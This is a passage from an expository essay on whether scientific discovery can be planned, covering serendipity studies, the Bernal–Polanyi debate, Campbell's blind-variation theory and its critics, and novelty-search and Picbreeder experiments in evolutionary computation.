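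People usually call a valuable accident in research serendipity, but the word has several meanings. The sociologist Robert Merton collected examples for decades. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, went through Merton's papers and sorted the examples by what the researchers were looking for and what they found.

| Type | What the researchers were doing | What they found | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
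| Walpolian | Working on one problem | The solution to another | Buchner wanted proteins for immunization and found that yeast extract ferments sugar without living cells |
| Mertonian | Working on one problem | Its solution, by an unexpected route | Goodyear had spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat when some touched a hot stove |
| Bushian | Exploring without a target | The solution to an existing problem | Fahlberg was studying the properties of sugar compounds and noticed a sweet taste on his hands |
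| Stephanian | Exploring without a target | An answer to a question nobody had asked yet | Benedictus dropped a flask that did not shatter, and later thought of safety glass |

Only the Mertonian type has a result that somebody specified in advance. Charles Goodyear was looking for heat-resistant rubber, so a funder could have estimated its value before he found it. An accident on the way to a known goal therefore doesn't support step 2, though writers often list it alongside the other types. Yaqub also distinguishes between serendipity that comes about through a theory, an observant person, a mistake or a network of contacts. He concludes that serendipity doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

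Surprising discoveries make better stories than expected ones, so people remember and repeat them more. Merton thought that many of his short anecdotes were exaggerated, understated or legends. He wrote reminders in the margins to check them, but never checked most of them. Sampat and Yaqub (2015), in a paper also called *Serendipity*, start from the idea that serendipity is "a hypothesis, not a fact".

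There is also an opposite bias, because scientists tend to write papers as if they had planned the whole investigation, and grant applicants have to promise results. Florey later said that his team had not thought of helping the sick when they began work on penicillin, but his grant application of September 1939 mentioned its promise as a treatment. It is hard to know which account to believe.

The obvious remedy is to count discoveries without first picking the surprising ones. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries. *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a summary of the work, says they include all 533 that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, as well as others from textbooks and lists of great scientists. About one in six involved a reported moment of serendipity. *Role of chance in scientific discoveries* cites a much higher estimate by the psychologist Kevin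 Dunbar and colleagues, that 30% to 50% of discoveries are in some sense accidental.

*Predictable serendipity* attributes most of the surprises to new tools. An improved microscope let people see cells, and a better spectrograph let them find the first known planet outside the solar system. Other researchers with the same instruments could have made the same discoveries. The paper concludes that science can speed up discovery by building tools deliberately.

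This seems to be good advice, but it only partly answers the argument about unknown unknowns. The one-in-six figure covers only discoveries with a reported accident, and people can find something nobody had imagined without any accident, as when somebody points a new telescope at the sky to see what is there. Someone who designs an instrument knows where it will let them look but not what they will see. A sample of discoveries also cannot show how many new tools revealed little.

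Loeb describes how a NASA panel in the early 1960s turned down a proposal for an X-ray telescope in space. The panel wrongly judged the scientific case to be weak because it expected the telescope to see little besides stars like the Sun. After the first X-ray satellite launched about a decade later, astronomers found matter falling into black holes, the remains of exploded stars and much else the panel had not expected. Loeb thinks funders should set aside perhaps 20% of their money for research without specified goals.

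Grants provide a much larger sample than famous discoveries. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) examined 90,962 NIH grants that began between 2008 and 2016. NIH labels each grant by disease and research area. Aslan and colleagues trained a program on these labels and used it to label the resulting papers. They then compared about 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a paper, and called a label unexpected if the paper had it but the grant did not.

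In 70% of the pairings, the paper had at least one unexpected label. Grouping similar labels, such as the two for tobacco, lowered the figure to 58%. Only 13% of the papers had no label in common with their grant, or 11% with the grouping. So most research strays somewhat from its stated subject, but very little ends up on an entirely different one.

Highly cited papers strayed about as far as the rest. Among the top 1% by citations, the figures differed from those for all papers by at most 1.4%. This counts somewhat against step 1, because highly cited papers should have strayed further if the most valuable results were also the most unexpected. But citations are a poor measure of value, and a label is a very coarse description of a result. A paper on a planned disease may contain an idea nobody had thought of, and researchers may have intended a result that was given a new label, as Aslan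 and colleagues point out.

They also compared ordinary grants with grants for which NIH had named a topic and invited proposals. Papers from the invited proposals were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected label, so naming a topic evidently doesn't stop researchers from finding other things.

Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023), in *How unpredictable is research impact?*, more directly compared the benefits that grant applicants predicted with those that universities later claimed. British universities have to submit examples of how their research has benefited the wider world for a national assessment that affects their funding. The study paired these examples with earlier grants, and the predicted and claimed benefits matched in 76% of the 209 pairs.

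That is high, but universities choose which examples to submit and may prefer research whose plan worked. The assessment also accepts only research from roughly the previous 20 years, so it misses benefits that take longer to appear.

### Bernal, Polanyi and the planning of science

Long before anyone had such figures, people were arguing about whether governments should plan science. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, complained that Britain spent only about 0.1% of its national income on research and wasted much of that through poor organisation. He wanted far more money for science, and a plan to direct it towards human needs, as he believed the Soviet Union was doing. He accepted that nobody can schedule a discovery, so he wanted the plan to be flexible, with room for fundamental research and regular revision as results came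 in.

His main opponent was Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy. When Polanyi visited Moscow in 1935, the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told him that pure science was a symptom of class society, and that scientists under socialism would voluntarily turn to the problems of the Five-Year Plan. Polanyi set out his alternative most fully in *The Republic of Science* (1962), which asks the reader to imagine a group of people putting together a huge jigsaw puzzle. They will work fastest if everyone can see the whole puzzle, so that each time somebody fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If each person worked alone on a share of the pieces, they would achieve little, because most of the pieces in a share would not fit each other. A leader could not plan the order of the pieces in advance either.

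Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate by adjusting their work to each other's published results. An authority that tried to direct them would have only its own knowledge to draw on. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it". He added that practical benefits are doubly unpredictable, because they depend on scientific advances that are themselves unpredictable. He recalled that in January 1945, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what practical use relativity might have, and neither could think of one.

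The anecdote is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that two clever men could not foresee an application that others had already foreseen. Thousands of people in the Manhattan Project could have answered the question if they had not been sworn to secrecy.

Polanyi's puzzle also gives less support to step 3 than his conclusion does. The people around the table have no overall plan, but each looks at the gap in front of them and chooses a piece that seems likely to fit. In the terms used earlier, Polanyi's scientists are partly sighted. He thought they could also judge work in neighbouring fields well enough to keep up standards across science.

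The weapons study, *Project Hindsight*, gives a reason for caution about that last claim. It reported that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people who were not the recognised experts of the time. In a sample of these cases, the researcher's peers had strongly disagreed about whether the approach had any merit. Each time, the person who turned out to be right had left the group and found money elsewhere. The report therefore recommended several sources of funding for every field, which a single plan or a single body of expert opinion would not guarantee.

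The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about markets in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He said there would be no point in running a race if people knew beforehand who would win. Competition between firms is likewise useful because nobody knows in advance which products people will want or how to make them most cheaply. He said competition serves the same purpose in science. He also admitted that its benefits are hard to check in a particular case, since anyone who knew what competition ought to discover would not need it.

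But each firm in Hayek's market plans a product and the steps to make it, and customers then select among the results. The market as a whole works by trial and selection even though each firm designs its product. The Manhattan Project worked similarly when it funded several ways of separating uranium at once. So even if a field as a whole advances by trial and selection, the people in it may not be guessing.

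In the United States the dispute was mainly between Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, and Senator Harley Kilgore. According to Aslan and colleagues, Bush argued in 1945 that medical progress often comes from "remote and unexpected sources", while Kilgore wanted to aim public research at social and economic goals. Aslan and colleagues' own figures support both men. Most papers go beyond the subject of the grant that funded them, as Bush would have expected, but most also address at least part of it, so government funding for research on a disease usually produces some research on that disease.

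### Why a state can reach the Moon but not end poverty

After 1969 people often asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon couldn't also fix its cities. Richard Nelson, whose 1959 paper had explained why firms neglect basic research, addressed the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). Part of his answer was political: the Moon landing made hardly anyone worse off, and everybody could agree on what would count as success. But people disagree about what causes poverty and what would count as ending it, and some remedies would make other people worse off.

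The rest of his answer, which he emphasised more in later work, was that know-how advances very unevenly. Rocket engineers could put an engine on a test stand, change one part and see within minutes whether it ran better. An engine that worked there would, with luck, also work on the launch pad. A new way of teaching poor children to read may take years to test, and even if it succeeds in one school, it may fail in the next because the teachers are different. More money and a firm deadline would not remove this difficulty.

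On this account, governments can plan an advance when people already know enough to specify the result and to tell quickly whether a step has brought it closer. The size or importance of the goal matters little. That would explain why the Moon landing was mostly design, even though it was among the most ambitious projects ever attempted.

The United States soon tried the approach on cancer, a different kind of problem. In 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, after a campaign that cited the Moon landing as a model. The cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman objected that an all-out effort at that point would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Much of the early money went into a search for viruses that cause cancer in humans, and researchers found far fewer than they had hoped. But the methods they developed for studying retroviruses helped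 others in the 1980s to identify the cause of AIDS, a disease unknown when the search began.

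## Does science advance by blind variation and selection?

Research that follows a plan, like the search for cancer viruses, can still be useful in ways that nobody planned. Donald Campbell, who set out his theory of blind variation and selective retention in 1960, thought every gain in knowledge involves going beyond what anyone could have planned. If he was right, step 3 of the argument is true of small advances as well as large ones.

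### Campbell's theory

Campbell divided the growth of knowledge into variation, testing and retention. An animal that wants to get past a fence might push against it in different places (variation), get through where there is a gap (the test) and remember the gap next time (retention). Campbell thought looking for the gap works the same way, because the animal's eyes search along the fence so that its body doesn't have to. A person can also search in thought, by imagining ways past the fence and rejecting those that seem bound to fail.

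Retention lets each trial start from earlier successes, which can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tries them in random order will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, the thief could solve the dials one at a time and would need about 22 attempts, even though the guesses would be just as blind. Research problems do not always signal partial success in this way, and computer experiments on search show how much that matters.

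Campbell thought that the trials must be blind, partly for a logical reason. If a scientist already knows that a trial will succeed, she learns nothing from its success. A trial that adds to knowledge must therefore go beyond what she knew, and to that extent it is blind. He wrote that real gains come from "explorations going beyond the limits of foresight" (quoted by the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, 2009).

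This is close to Popper's argument about future knowledge and has a similar weakness. It shows that the scientist could not have been certain, but not that she had no idea. A doctor who thinks a drug has an 80% chance of working still learns something when it works.

Campbell knew that people rarely guess wildly, and explained this with "vicarious selectors", which stand in for the test that the world would otherwise apply. For example, natural selection has made injuries painful, so an animal can learn to avoid fire before one kills it. Retained knowledge works the same way, as the Principia Cybernetica Web explains, because people can check a new idea against it before trying the idea out. The selectors can themselves vary and undergo selection, so Campbell pictured a hierarchy in which the selectors at each level came from trials at another.

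In 1974 he called this approach evolutionary epistemology but refused the title of founder, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* separates two projects that share the name. One explains how brains and senses evolved, and the other treats the history of ideas as a kind of evolution. Step 3 depends on the second, which compares biology and science roughly as follows.

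| | Biology | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varies | Genes, through mutation and recombination | Hypotheses, methods and instruments |
| What selects | Survival and reproduction in a particular environment | Experiments, calculations and other scientists' criticism |
| What the next generation inherits | The genes of the survivors | Ideas that passed the tests, through papers, textbooks and training |

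### Popper, Kuhn and Hull

Popper gave his own version in *Objective Knowledge* (1972). He thought all learning goes from a problem to a tentative theory, then to eliminating errors, and then to a new problem. An amoeba and Einstein both learn this way, but Einstein can write his theory down and look for its faults, whereas the amoeba may die of its mistakes.

Popper was arguing against the "bucket theory of the mind", in which observations pour in and turn into knowledge by themselves. His argument required only that people have to propose theories and may be wrong, not that they propose them blindly. Kronfeldner notes that by 1974 Popper had accepted that existing knowledge guides people's guesses. *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, a slide presentation on Campbell's theory, treats "blind variation" as roughly equivalent to Popper's "bold conjecture", but people can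 make bold conjectures deliberately.

Thomas Kuhn ended *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by comparing the development of science to Darwinian evolution. He thought the idea that species change without a goal had troubled Darwin's readers most. Kuhn suggested that science likewise evolves from earlier and cruder ideas but not towards a final true account of nature.

This claim is about science as a whole. Individual scientists can still have goals, and Kuhn thought they spend most of their time on puzzles whose solutions they largely expect. So someone can accept his remark and still believe that most research is design.

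The philosopher David Hull worked out the social side of the comparison in *Science as a Process* (1988). In his account, ideas are copied as genes are, and scientists carry them and compete to spread them. Scientists want credit, which they get when others use their work. They also depend on other people's results, which gives them a reason to check those results. Hull thought this explained why scientists punish fraud more severely than plagiarism, since plagiarism harms the original author but invented data can harm everyone who relies on them.

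In biology, unsuccessful variants disappear because their carriers die or leave fewer offspring. The physicist Max Planck similarly said that a new scientific theory wins because its opponents die. Hull and two colleagues tested this in 1978 on British scientists' reception of Darwin's theory, and found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how soon they accepted it. Evidently, an idea can also lose support because scientists change their minds.

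Hull's account works whether or not scientists form their hypotheses blindly, and Hull rejected that part of the analogy. But selection of this kind does not necessarily favour true or valuable ideas. In his last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), Campbell stressed that many selection processes in science work against truth, especially those that keep science going as a social system. For example, a laboratory may prefer an idea because it will bring in the next grant.

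### Measuring sightedness

Campbell never defined blindness precisely. He said that blind trials do not depend on the conditions in which they occur, and that a correct trial is no more likely to come early in a series than late, or to occur than an incorrect one. The psychologist Dean Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, replaced this with a scale. Roughly speaking, trials are sighted to the degree that the likelier ones are also the better ones. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1:

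- *p* is the chance that the person will come up with it.
- *u* is how useful it turns out to be.
- *v* is how far the person knew its usefulness beforehand.

The sightedness of the idea is then

s = p × u × v

When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, *s* is about 1, because the formula comes to mind at once, it works, and she knows it will. Simonton includes *v* so that lucky guesses don't count as sight. Someone who always calls heads on a coin that happens to be weighted towards heads will usually be right without knowing why.

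One of Simonton's examples is James Watson's search for how the four bases of DNA (A, T, G and C) pair inside the double helix. Simonton counts four possible arrangements. Each base could pair with its own kind, or A could pair with T, G or C, leaving the other two to pair with each other. In fact, A pairs with T and G with C. Erwin Chargaff had already found that DNA contains about as much A as T, and about as much G as C, which points to this arrangement. Simonton's later review, *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), says that Watson did not use Chargaff's finding, and that his search would have been far more sighted if he had.

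Suppose a blind searcher is equally likely to try any of the four arrangements first. A sighted searcher, who knows Chargaff's finding, has a 70% chance of starting with the right arrangement and a 10% chance for each of the others. A misled searcher, who believes a mistaken theory, has a 70% chance of starting with a particular wrong arrangement and a 10% chance for each of the others, including the right one. Nobody tries the same arrangement twice, and after each failure the chances of the remaining arrangements stay in the same proportion to one another. For simplicity, *v* equals *p* for the right arrangement.

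| Searcher | Chance that the first trial is right | Average number of trials needed | Sightedness of the right arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | 25% | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| Sighted | 70% | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| Misled | 10% | 2.9 | 0.01 |

All three searchers eventually find the answer, because they test each arrangement and can recognise the right one. Knowledge saves the sighted searcher about one trial in this example, and would save far more if there were a million arrangements. A searcher with false knowledge needs more trials than one with no knowledge.

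Simonton applies the scale to a whole set of ideas by averaging *s* over all of them, so a set of four with one right answer can never score above 0.25, even for somebody who knows the answer. Simonton says that such a person in effect has only one idea, but then the score depends on how many bad ideas one chooses to count.

Simonton uses the same three numbers to define how creative an idea is:

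c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Simonton defines an idea as creative if it is original, useful and surprising to the person who has it. The right arrangement of the bases gets a creativity score of 0.56 for the blind searcher and only 0.09 for the sighted one. He concludes that highly creative ideas cannot be highly sighted, which follows from his definitions.

Simonton's result does not by itself support step 1, the claim that the most valuable results are ones nobody had conceived of. The usefulness of the arrangement, *u*, is 1 for both searchers, just as the structure of DNA is worth the same to medicine however surprised its discoverer was. One would also have to show that the most surprising ideas are the most valuable, and his formulas leave that open.

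### Do scientists form hypotheses blindly?

In *Computational Philosophy of Science* (1988), the philosopher Paul Thagard objected that scientists form hypotheses on purpose. They notice something puzzling and look for an idea that would explain it, so hypotheses, unlike mutations, tend to appear when and where people need them. Thagard had helped write a computer program that formed hypotheses only while working on a problem, and it arrived at a wave theory of sound. He thought selection differs too, because scientists judge theories by fairly general standards, such as how much they explain, whereas natural selection favours whatever suits the local conditions.

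Kronfeldner illustrates the point with August Kekulé, who proposed in the 1860s that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Kekulé was an expert on how carbon atoms bond and knew the chemical properties that a structure for benzene had to explain. Even if the idea came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, as popular accounts say, this knowledge made some structures more likely to occur to him than others. He then used the same knowledge to judge the ring. Kronfeldner calls this coupling, meaning that some of the same factors influence both which ideas arise and which ones survive.

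There is good evidence that mutations are not coupled in this way. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed each one to a virus that kills the bacteria. If contact with the virus had made some bacteria resistant, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, many had few or no survivors, and some had a great many. The natural explanation was that mutations had occurred at random times as the cultures grew, before exposure to the virus, and that an early mutation had left many resistant descendants. Nobody has comparable evidence that scientists' ideas arise regardless of what would be useful.

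Much of the dispute comes from the word "blind", to which Kronfeldner gives three meanings:

- **Random:** every trial is equally likely. This isn't true even of mutations, because some parts of the genome mutate more often than others.
- **Undirected:** whether a trial would be useful has no influence on its chance of occurring. Biologists generally accept this of mutations, but Kekulé's case and many psychological experiments count against it for hypotheses.
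- **Unjustified:** the person doesn't know in advance that the trial will succeed. This is true of hypotheses, and Campbell himself adopted the word in 1974.

Kronfeldner thinks that the theory of scientific discovery as blind variation is defensible only if "blind" means "unjustified", and that it is then nearly trivial. The theory is then only that people make mistakes and have to check their ideas, which nobody denies. It does not explain how Kekulé came to think of a ring structure for benzene.

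Defenders of a stronger theory could suppose that the blind trials are unconscious. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested in 1908 that the mind combines ideas blindly while a person takes a break from a problem, and that only the promising combinations reach consciousness. Simonton once held a similar view. But Kronfeldner cites experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues in which a longer break did not make people more likely to solve a problem. They did better when they had got stuck and then came across a helpful clue by chance during the break. Even then, their knowledge of the problem seems to have helped them recognise the clue.

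Simonton replies that Kronfeldner judges the theory by a biological standard it doesn't have to meet. The philosopher Alexander Bain proposed something similar in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*, and advised inventors to "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments". Simonton also argues that blindness comes in degrees, since a legally blind person can still see a little.

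Kronfeldner agrees that directedness comes in degrees, and uses "undirected" only when there is none. So the two disagree more about terminology than about how scientists think. But step 3, the claim that researchers can't steer towards large advances, requires a good deal of blindness, whatever one calls it.

### Do ideas form a population?

In *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity* (2011), the psychologist Liane Gabora also objects to the selection half of the theory. Natural selection works on a population whose members exist at the same time and face roughly the same conditions. A thinker usually has one idea after another, and each changes the standard by which she judges the next. When one approach fails, for example, she learns something about what a solution must do. Gabora therefore denies that the thinker is selecting from such a population.

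Ideas also lack clear parents. Biologists can measure how closely two organisms are related, but any idea can combine with any other. Organisms don't pass on most of what happens to them during their lives (Gabora's example is a mother's tattoo), whereas people improve an idea while thinking about it and pass on the improved version. Gabora thinks creative people generate a few possibilities intelligently instead of many blindly.

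These problems are serious for anyone who wants to apply the mathematics of evolution to a single mind, but less serious for the looser claim that science advances by trial and testing. An inventor who tries ten designs one after another still rejects nine of them, even if each failure changes what she looks for. A whole field also resembles a population more closely than one mind does, since many laboratories may work on the same problem at once, and Hull's account is about competition of that kind.

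Gabora also argues that if people generate ideas intelligently, their intelligence explains their progress and selection explains little. The DNA example suggests that each can explain part of it. With one guess and no way to test it, a sighted searcher would be right 70% of the time and a blind searcher 25%. Testing raises both to 100%, so it contributes more to the blind search, but both searchers need it. How much progress comes from good guesses and how much from good tests has to be judged field by field.

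### Can anything refute the theory?

Campbell replied to critics who cited people like Kekulé that scientists do have foresight, but that it is itself the product of earlier selection. Kekulé could make a good guess about benzene because other chemists had already tried and rejected many ideas about molecules. Those chemists could reason about molecules because evolution had produced brains capable of it. Heylighen (1991), in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, follows Campbell in postulating that foresight can always be traced back this way, so that any trial that is not blind relies on knowledge gained from earlier blind trials. His main reason is simplicity, since the foreknowledge would otherwise need another explanation, perhaps an appeal to God.

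Edward Stein and Peter Lipton developed this reply in 1989. They pointed out that evolution is also constrained, because an animal that already has half a wing is unlikely to have descendants with an arm in its place. They thought a scientist's knowledge limits her hypotheses in much the same way. Kronfeldner answers that the comparison fails because the criteria that select hypotheses in science also influence which ones scientists think of. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry made him more likely to think of structures that chemists would accept, whereas tall trees may favour giraffes with long necks but don't make giraffes more likely to be born with them.

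Campbell's reply also makes the theory very hard to refute. If a historian shows that a scientist had good reasons for choosing a hypothesis, a defender can trace those reasons to earlier trials. If the historian shows that those trials were also made for good reasons, the defender can go back further, eventually to the evolution of the brain, which historical records don't cover. No episode in the history of science could then count against the theory. Popper once made a similar complaint about natural selection, calling it a "metaphysical research programme", though he later took much of it back.

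A claim that can't be refuted can still be true, and it is hard to see where foresight could have come from except earlier trials. But this explains only the origin of foresight. A chart that sailors made by running aground still shows the next ship where the rocks are. Step 3 requires that today's researchers cannot steer towards a valuable result, and Campbell concedes in his reply that they can to some extent.

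Simonton has tried to make the theory testable by drawing narrower predictions from it. If people can't tell beforehand which trials will work, they should produce many useless ones, and later trials in a series should not be steadily better than earlier ones. He tested this on Picasso's 45 dated sketches for *Guernica*, including an abandoned one of a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. People who didn't know the order of the sketches ranked the figures by how close they seemed to the finished work. Their rankings largely agreed, and by those rankings Picasso had not moved steadily towards the final version.

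Gabora doubts that this is evidence of blindness. Picasso may have switched from one part of the painting to another, or used a sketch to find out what he wanted. A sighted searcher may also need several attempts. In the DNA example, someone with a 70% chance of being right the first time still has a 30% chance of needing another attempt.

Simonton also predicted that the share of a person's works that succeed should stay about the same throughout a career. Sinatra and colleagues found a similar pattern, the random-impact rule, among physicists. But in his 2022 review, Simonton admits that Campbell's theory was about thoughts, not finished works, and that applying it to works distorted it. The pattern is also weak evidence for blind thinking because, as Kronfeldner notes, a career depends on so many things besides how ideas arise that the timing of successes could look random under almost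 any theory.

### Judging a partly sighted search

If research were wholly blind, reviewers' scores would be useless for choosing between projects. NIH scores are slightly better than that. When Fang and colleagues compared pairs of grants, reviewers had given the better score to the more successful grant 54% of the time, where chance would give 50% and perfect prediction 100%. This measures only how well reviewers predict success. Applicants may predict it better, since they know their own work better and have discarded many ideas before they write a proposal.

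The less a funder knows about which approach will work, the more it gains by spreading its money across several projects. Suppose that each of the four arrangements of the DNA bases needs its own expensive project. A funder with no idea which is right has a 25% chance of success with one project and a 50% chance with two. If the funder instead has good reason to give one arrangement a 70% chance and each of the others 10%, a second project raises its chance of success only from 70% to 80%. This principle is hard to apply, because a misled funder, like the NASA panel that turned down the X-ray telescope, can feel as confident as a well-informed one.

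The DNA example also assumes that somebody has already listed the four arrangements, but an unknown unknown would not be on such a list. Simonton's formula assigns a *p* of zero to an idea that the person cannot yet think of, and provides no other information about it. A researcher may therefore be very good at choosing between known hypotheses in a field where nobody has thought of the most important one.

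The search for the missing one is still not completely blind, because the same trial can be sighted for one purpose and blind for another. Brock's choice of hot springs was sighted as a way to find unusual microbes but blind as a way to copy DNA, since in 1966 nobody was judging microbes by whether their enzymes would survive repeated heating in a test tube. Reviewers can apply only the tests that exist at the time, but their judgments will still provide some information about unforeseen uses if projects that do well by today's tests also tend to do well by later ones. Li and Agha's patent data suggest that they do, at least slightly.

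## Does a fixed goal help or hinder discovery?

Computer scientists call a goal deceptive when the apparent signs of progress towards it are misleading. A bicycle lock is easy to open if each dial clicks at the right digit, but if the dials clicked at wrong digits, a thief who listened for the clicks would do worse than one who ignored them. Similarly, people who try to escape a Chinese finger trap by pulling their fingers apart only tighten it. They have to push their fingers together first.

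Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that the more ambitious a goal is, the more likely it is to be deceptive, because the intermediate steps, or "stepping stones", need not resemble the result. This supports step 3 in a different way from Campbell's theory, since even exact measurements of how close each attempt comes to the goal could lead a researcher into a dead end.

### Novelty search

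Lehman and Stanley tested their idea on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network, a program made of connected units, steers each robot. The usual way to evolve such networks is to score each one by how near the exit its robot finishes, breed from the best and repeat. Their alternative, novelty search, works as follows:

1. Create a population of small networks with random connections.
2. Let each network steer a robot for a fixed time, and record where the robot finishes.
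3. Give each network a novelty score, which is the average distance from its robot's finishing place to the *k* nearest ones in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the finishing place to the archive, so that later robots get little credit for going there again.
5. Breed the next generation from the networks with the highest scores, making random changes, and return to step 2.

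The novelty score is therefore

ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where *d₁* to *dₖ* are the distances to the *k* nearest finishing places. With *k* at 3, a robot in a crowded dead end might have neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, and would score 2. A robot in an unvisited corner, with neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, would score 25 even if the corner was further from the exit. The program uses the exit only to decide when to stop.

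Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with scoring by distance and with choosing parents at random. The table shows the number of runs in which a robot reached the exit.

| Maze | Novelty search | Scoring by distance to the exit | Random parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, scoring by distance always worked, but it took about 56,000 trials on average, while novelty search took 18,000. In the hard maze, which Lehman and Stanley designed to be more deceptive, a robot has to move well away from the exit before reaching it. Scoring by distance did no better there than choosing parents at random.

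The program failed because it used distance from the goal as its guide, but people can pursue a goal without doing that. The blog post *Review Essay* mentions experiments in which animals see food behind a transparent fence. Dogs and chimpanzees can generally go round the fence, while chickens find this harder. Dogs presumably want the food as much as chickens do, but they can move away from it for a while.

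Novelty search also made some use of the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished because the goal in a maze is to reach a particular place. When they compared robots only by their distance from the exit, so that two robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticises the method because its results depend on the user's beliefs about which differences matter.

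### When there is too much to explore

Novelty search works in an enclosed maze partly because the robots run out of other new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could wander off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Scoring by distance succeeded in 2. A robot could always get a high novelty score by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Research is more like the open maze, since there are endless untried experiments and most of them, such as weighing every pebble on a beach, are not worth doing.

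Novelty search can still work when many behaviours are possible. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, the search did about as well as before. They suggest this is because the networks start small, and small networks mostly produce simple paths.

*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that novelty search did worse when it compared groups of robots on four features than on two features directly related to the task. According to *BR-NS* (2021), most experiments with novelty search use fewer than eight features for these comparisons. They therefore provide little evidence about a search as varied as science.

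### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let people breed pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the program produced 15 more by randomly altering the networks that had drawn them. Users could publish a result for others to develop further. The site as a whole had no target, but its users found thousands of interesting pictures, including a butterfly, a car and a skull.

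Picbreeder users reached the skull in 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users chose these pictures because they liked them, without a skull in mind. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same software could find such pictures again when given them as targets. They chose six Picbreeder images and replaced the human users with a score for how closely each new picture resembled the target. They ran the search 20 times for each image, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

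| Target | Generations it took on Picbreeder | Runs that found it again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The one run that found the eye needed 4,840 generations. The successful runs also produced more complicated networks. The new versions of the crescent used about 20 functions on average, compared with 7 in the original. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would have made matters worse, because it would have penalised the skull's ancestors more heavily for not looking like a skull.

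The comparison is less fair than it looks. At 15 pictures per generation, the skull's 74 generations amount to 1,110 pictures, while each failed run went through 4.5 million. But the 1,110 leave out all the pictures that other users bred on paths that didn't lead to the skull. Woolley and Stanley also chose images that had already turned out well, so the runs may have failed because the original discoveries were lucky, not because the runs had a fixed goal.

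They anticipated part of this objection and replied that the real achievement of Picbreeder is that it keeps producing interesting pictures, even if it never produces the same one twice. They add that evolution has never produced the same organism in two separate lineages either. This is a good defence of Picbreeder, but it supports a different claim, that a search without a target finds many good things. A fair test of that claim would give searches with and without a target the same number of pictures and count everything of value that each found.

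The users' taste may matter as much as the lack of a target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users. The models had no target, but their pictures were less varied and less striking than those in the human archive of 9,758 images. People took bigger leaps; one line of pictures, for example, went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car. On a measure of visual variety, the models scored 0.614, about the same as a version that made every choice at random (0.610). Making a quarter of the choices at random raised the score slightly, to 0.638.

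### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley returned to the skull with a different method of search. They trained a network to draw it by gradient descent, the standard method in modern AI, which repeatedly adjusts every connection to reduce the error. The network learned to draw a virtually identical skull. So Woolley and Stanley's failure depended partly on the method of search, and a fixed target does not always prevent success.

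However, Kumar and colleagues could train the network only because they already had a finished skull image to compare its output with, and Picbreeder's users had found that image without looking for it. Somebody looking for a new drug or theory has no finished example to compare against. Kumar and colleagues also had to adapt the original network's layout, because gradient descent failed when they used it unchanged.

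The two networks were also organised very differently. In the Picbreeder network, the two halves of the skull came mostly from the same parts, and separate parts controlled features such as the mouth and eyes. Changing a single connection could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network had in effect learned the left and right halves separately, and changing one of its connections just distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation unified and factored, and the second fractured and entangled.

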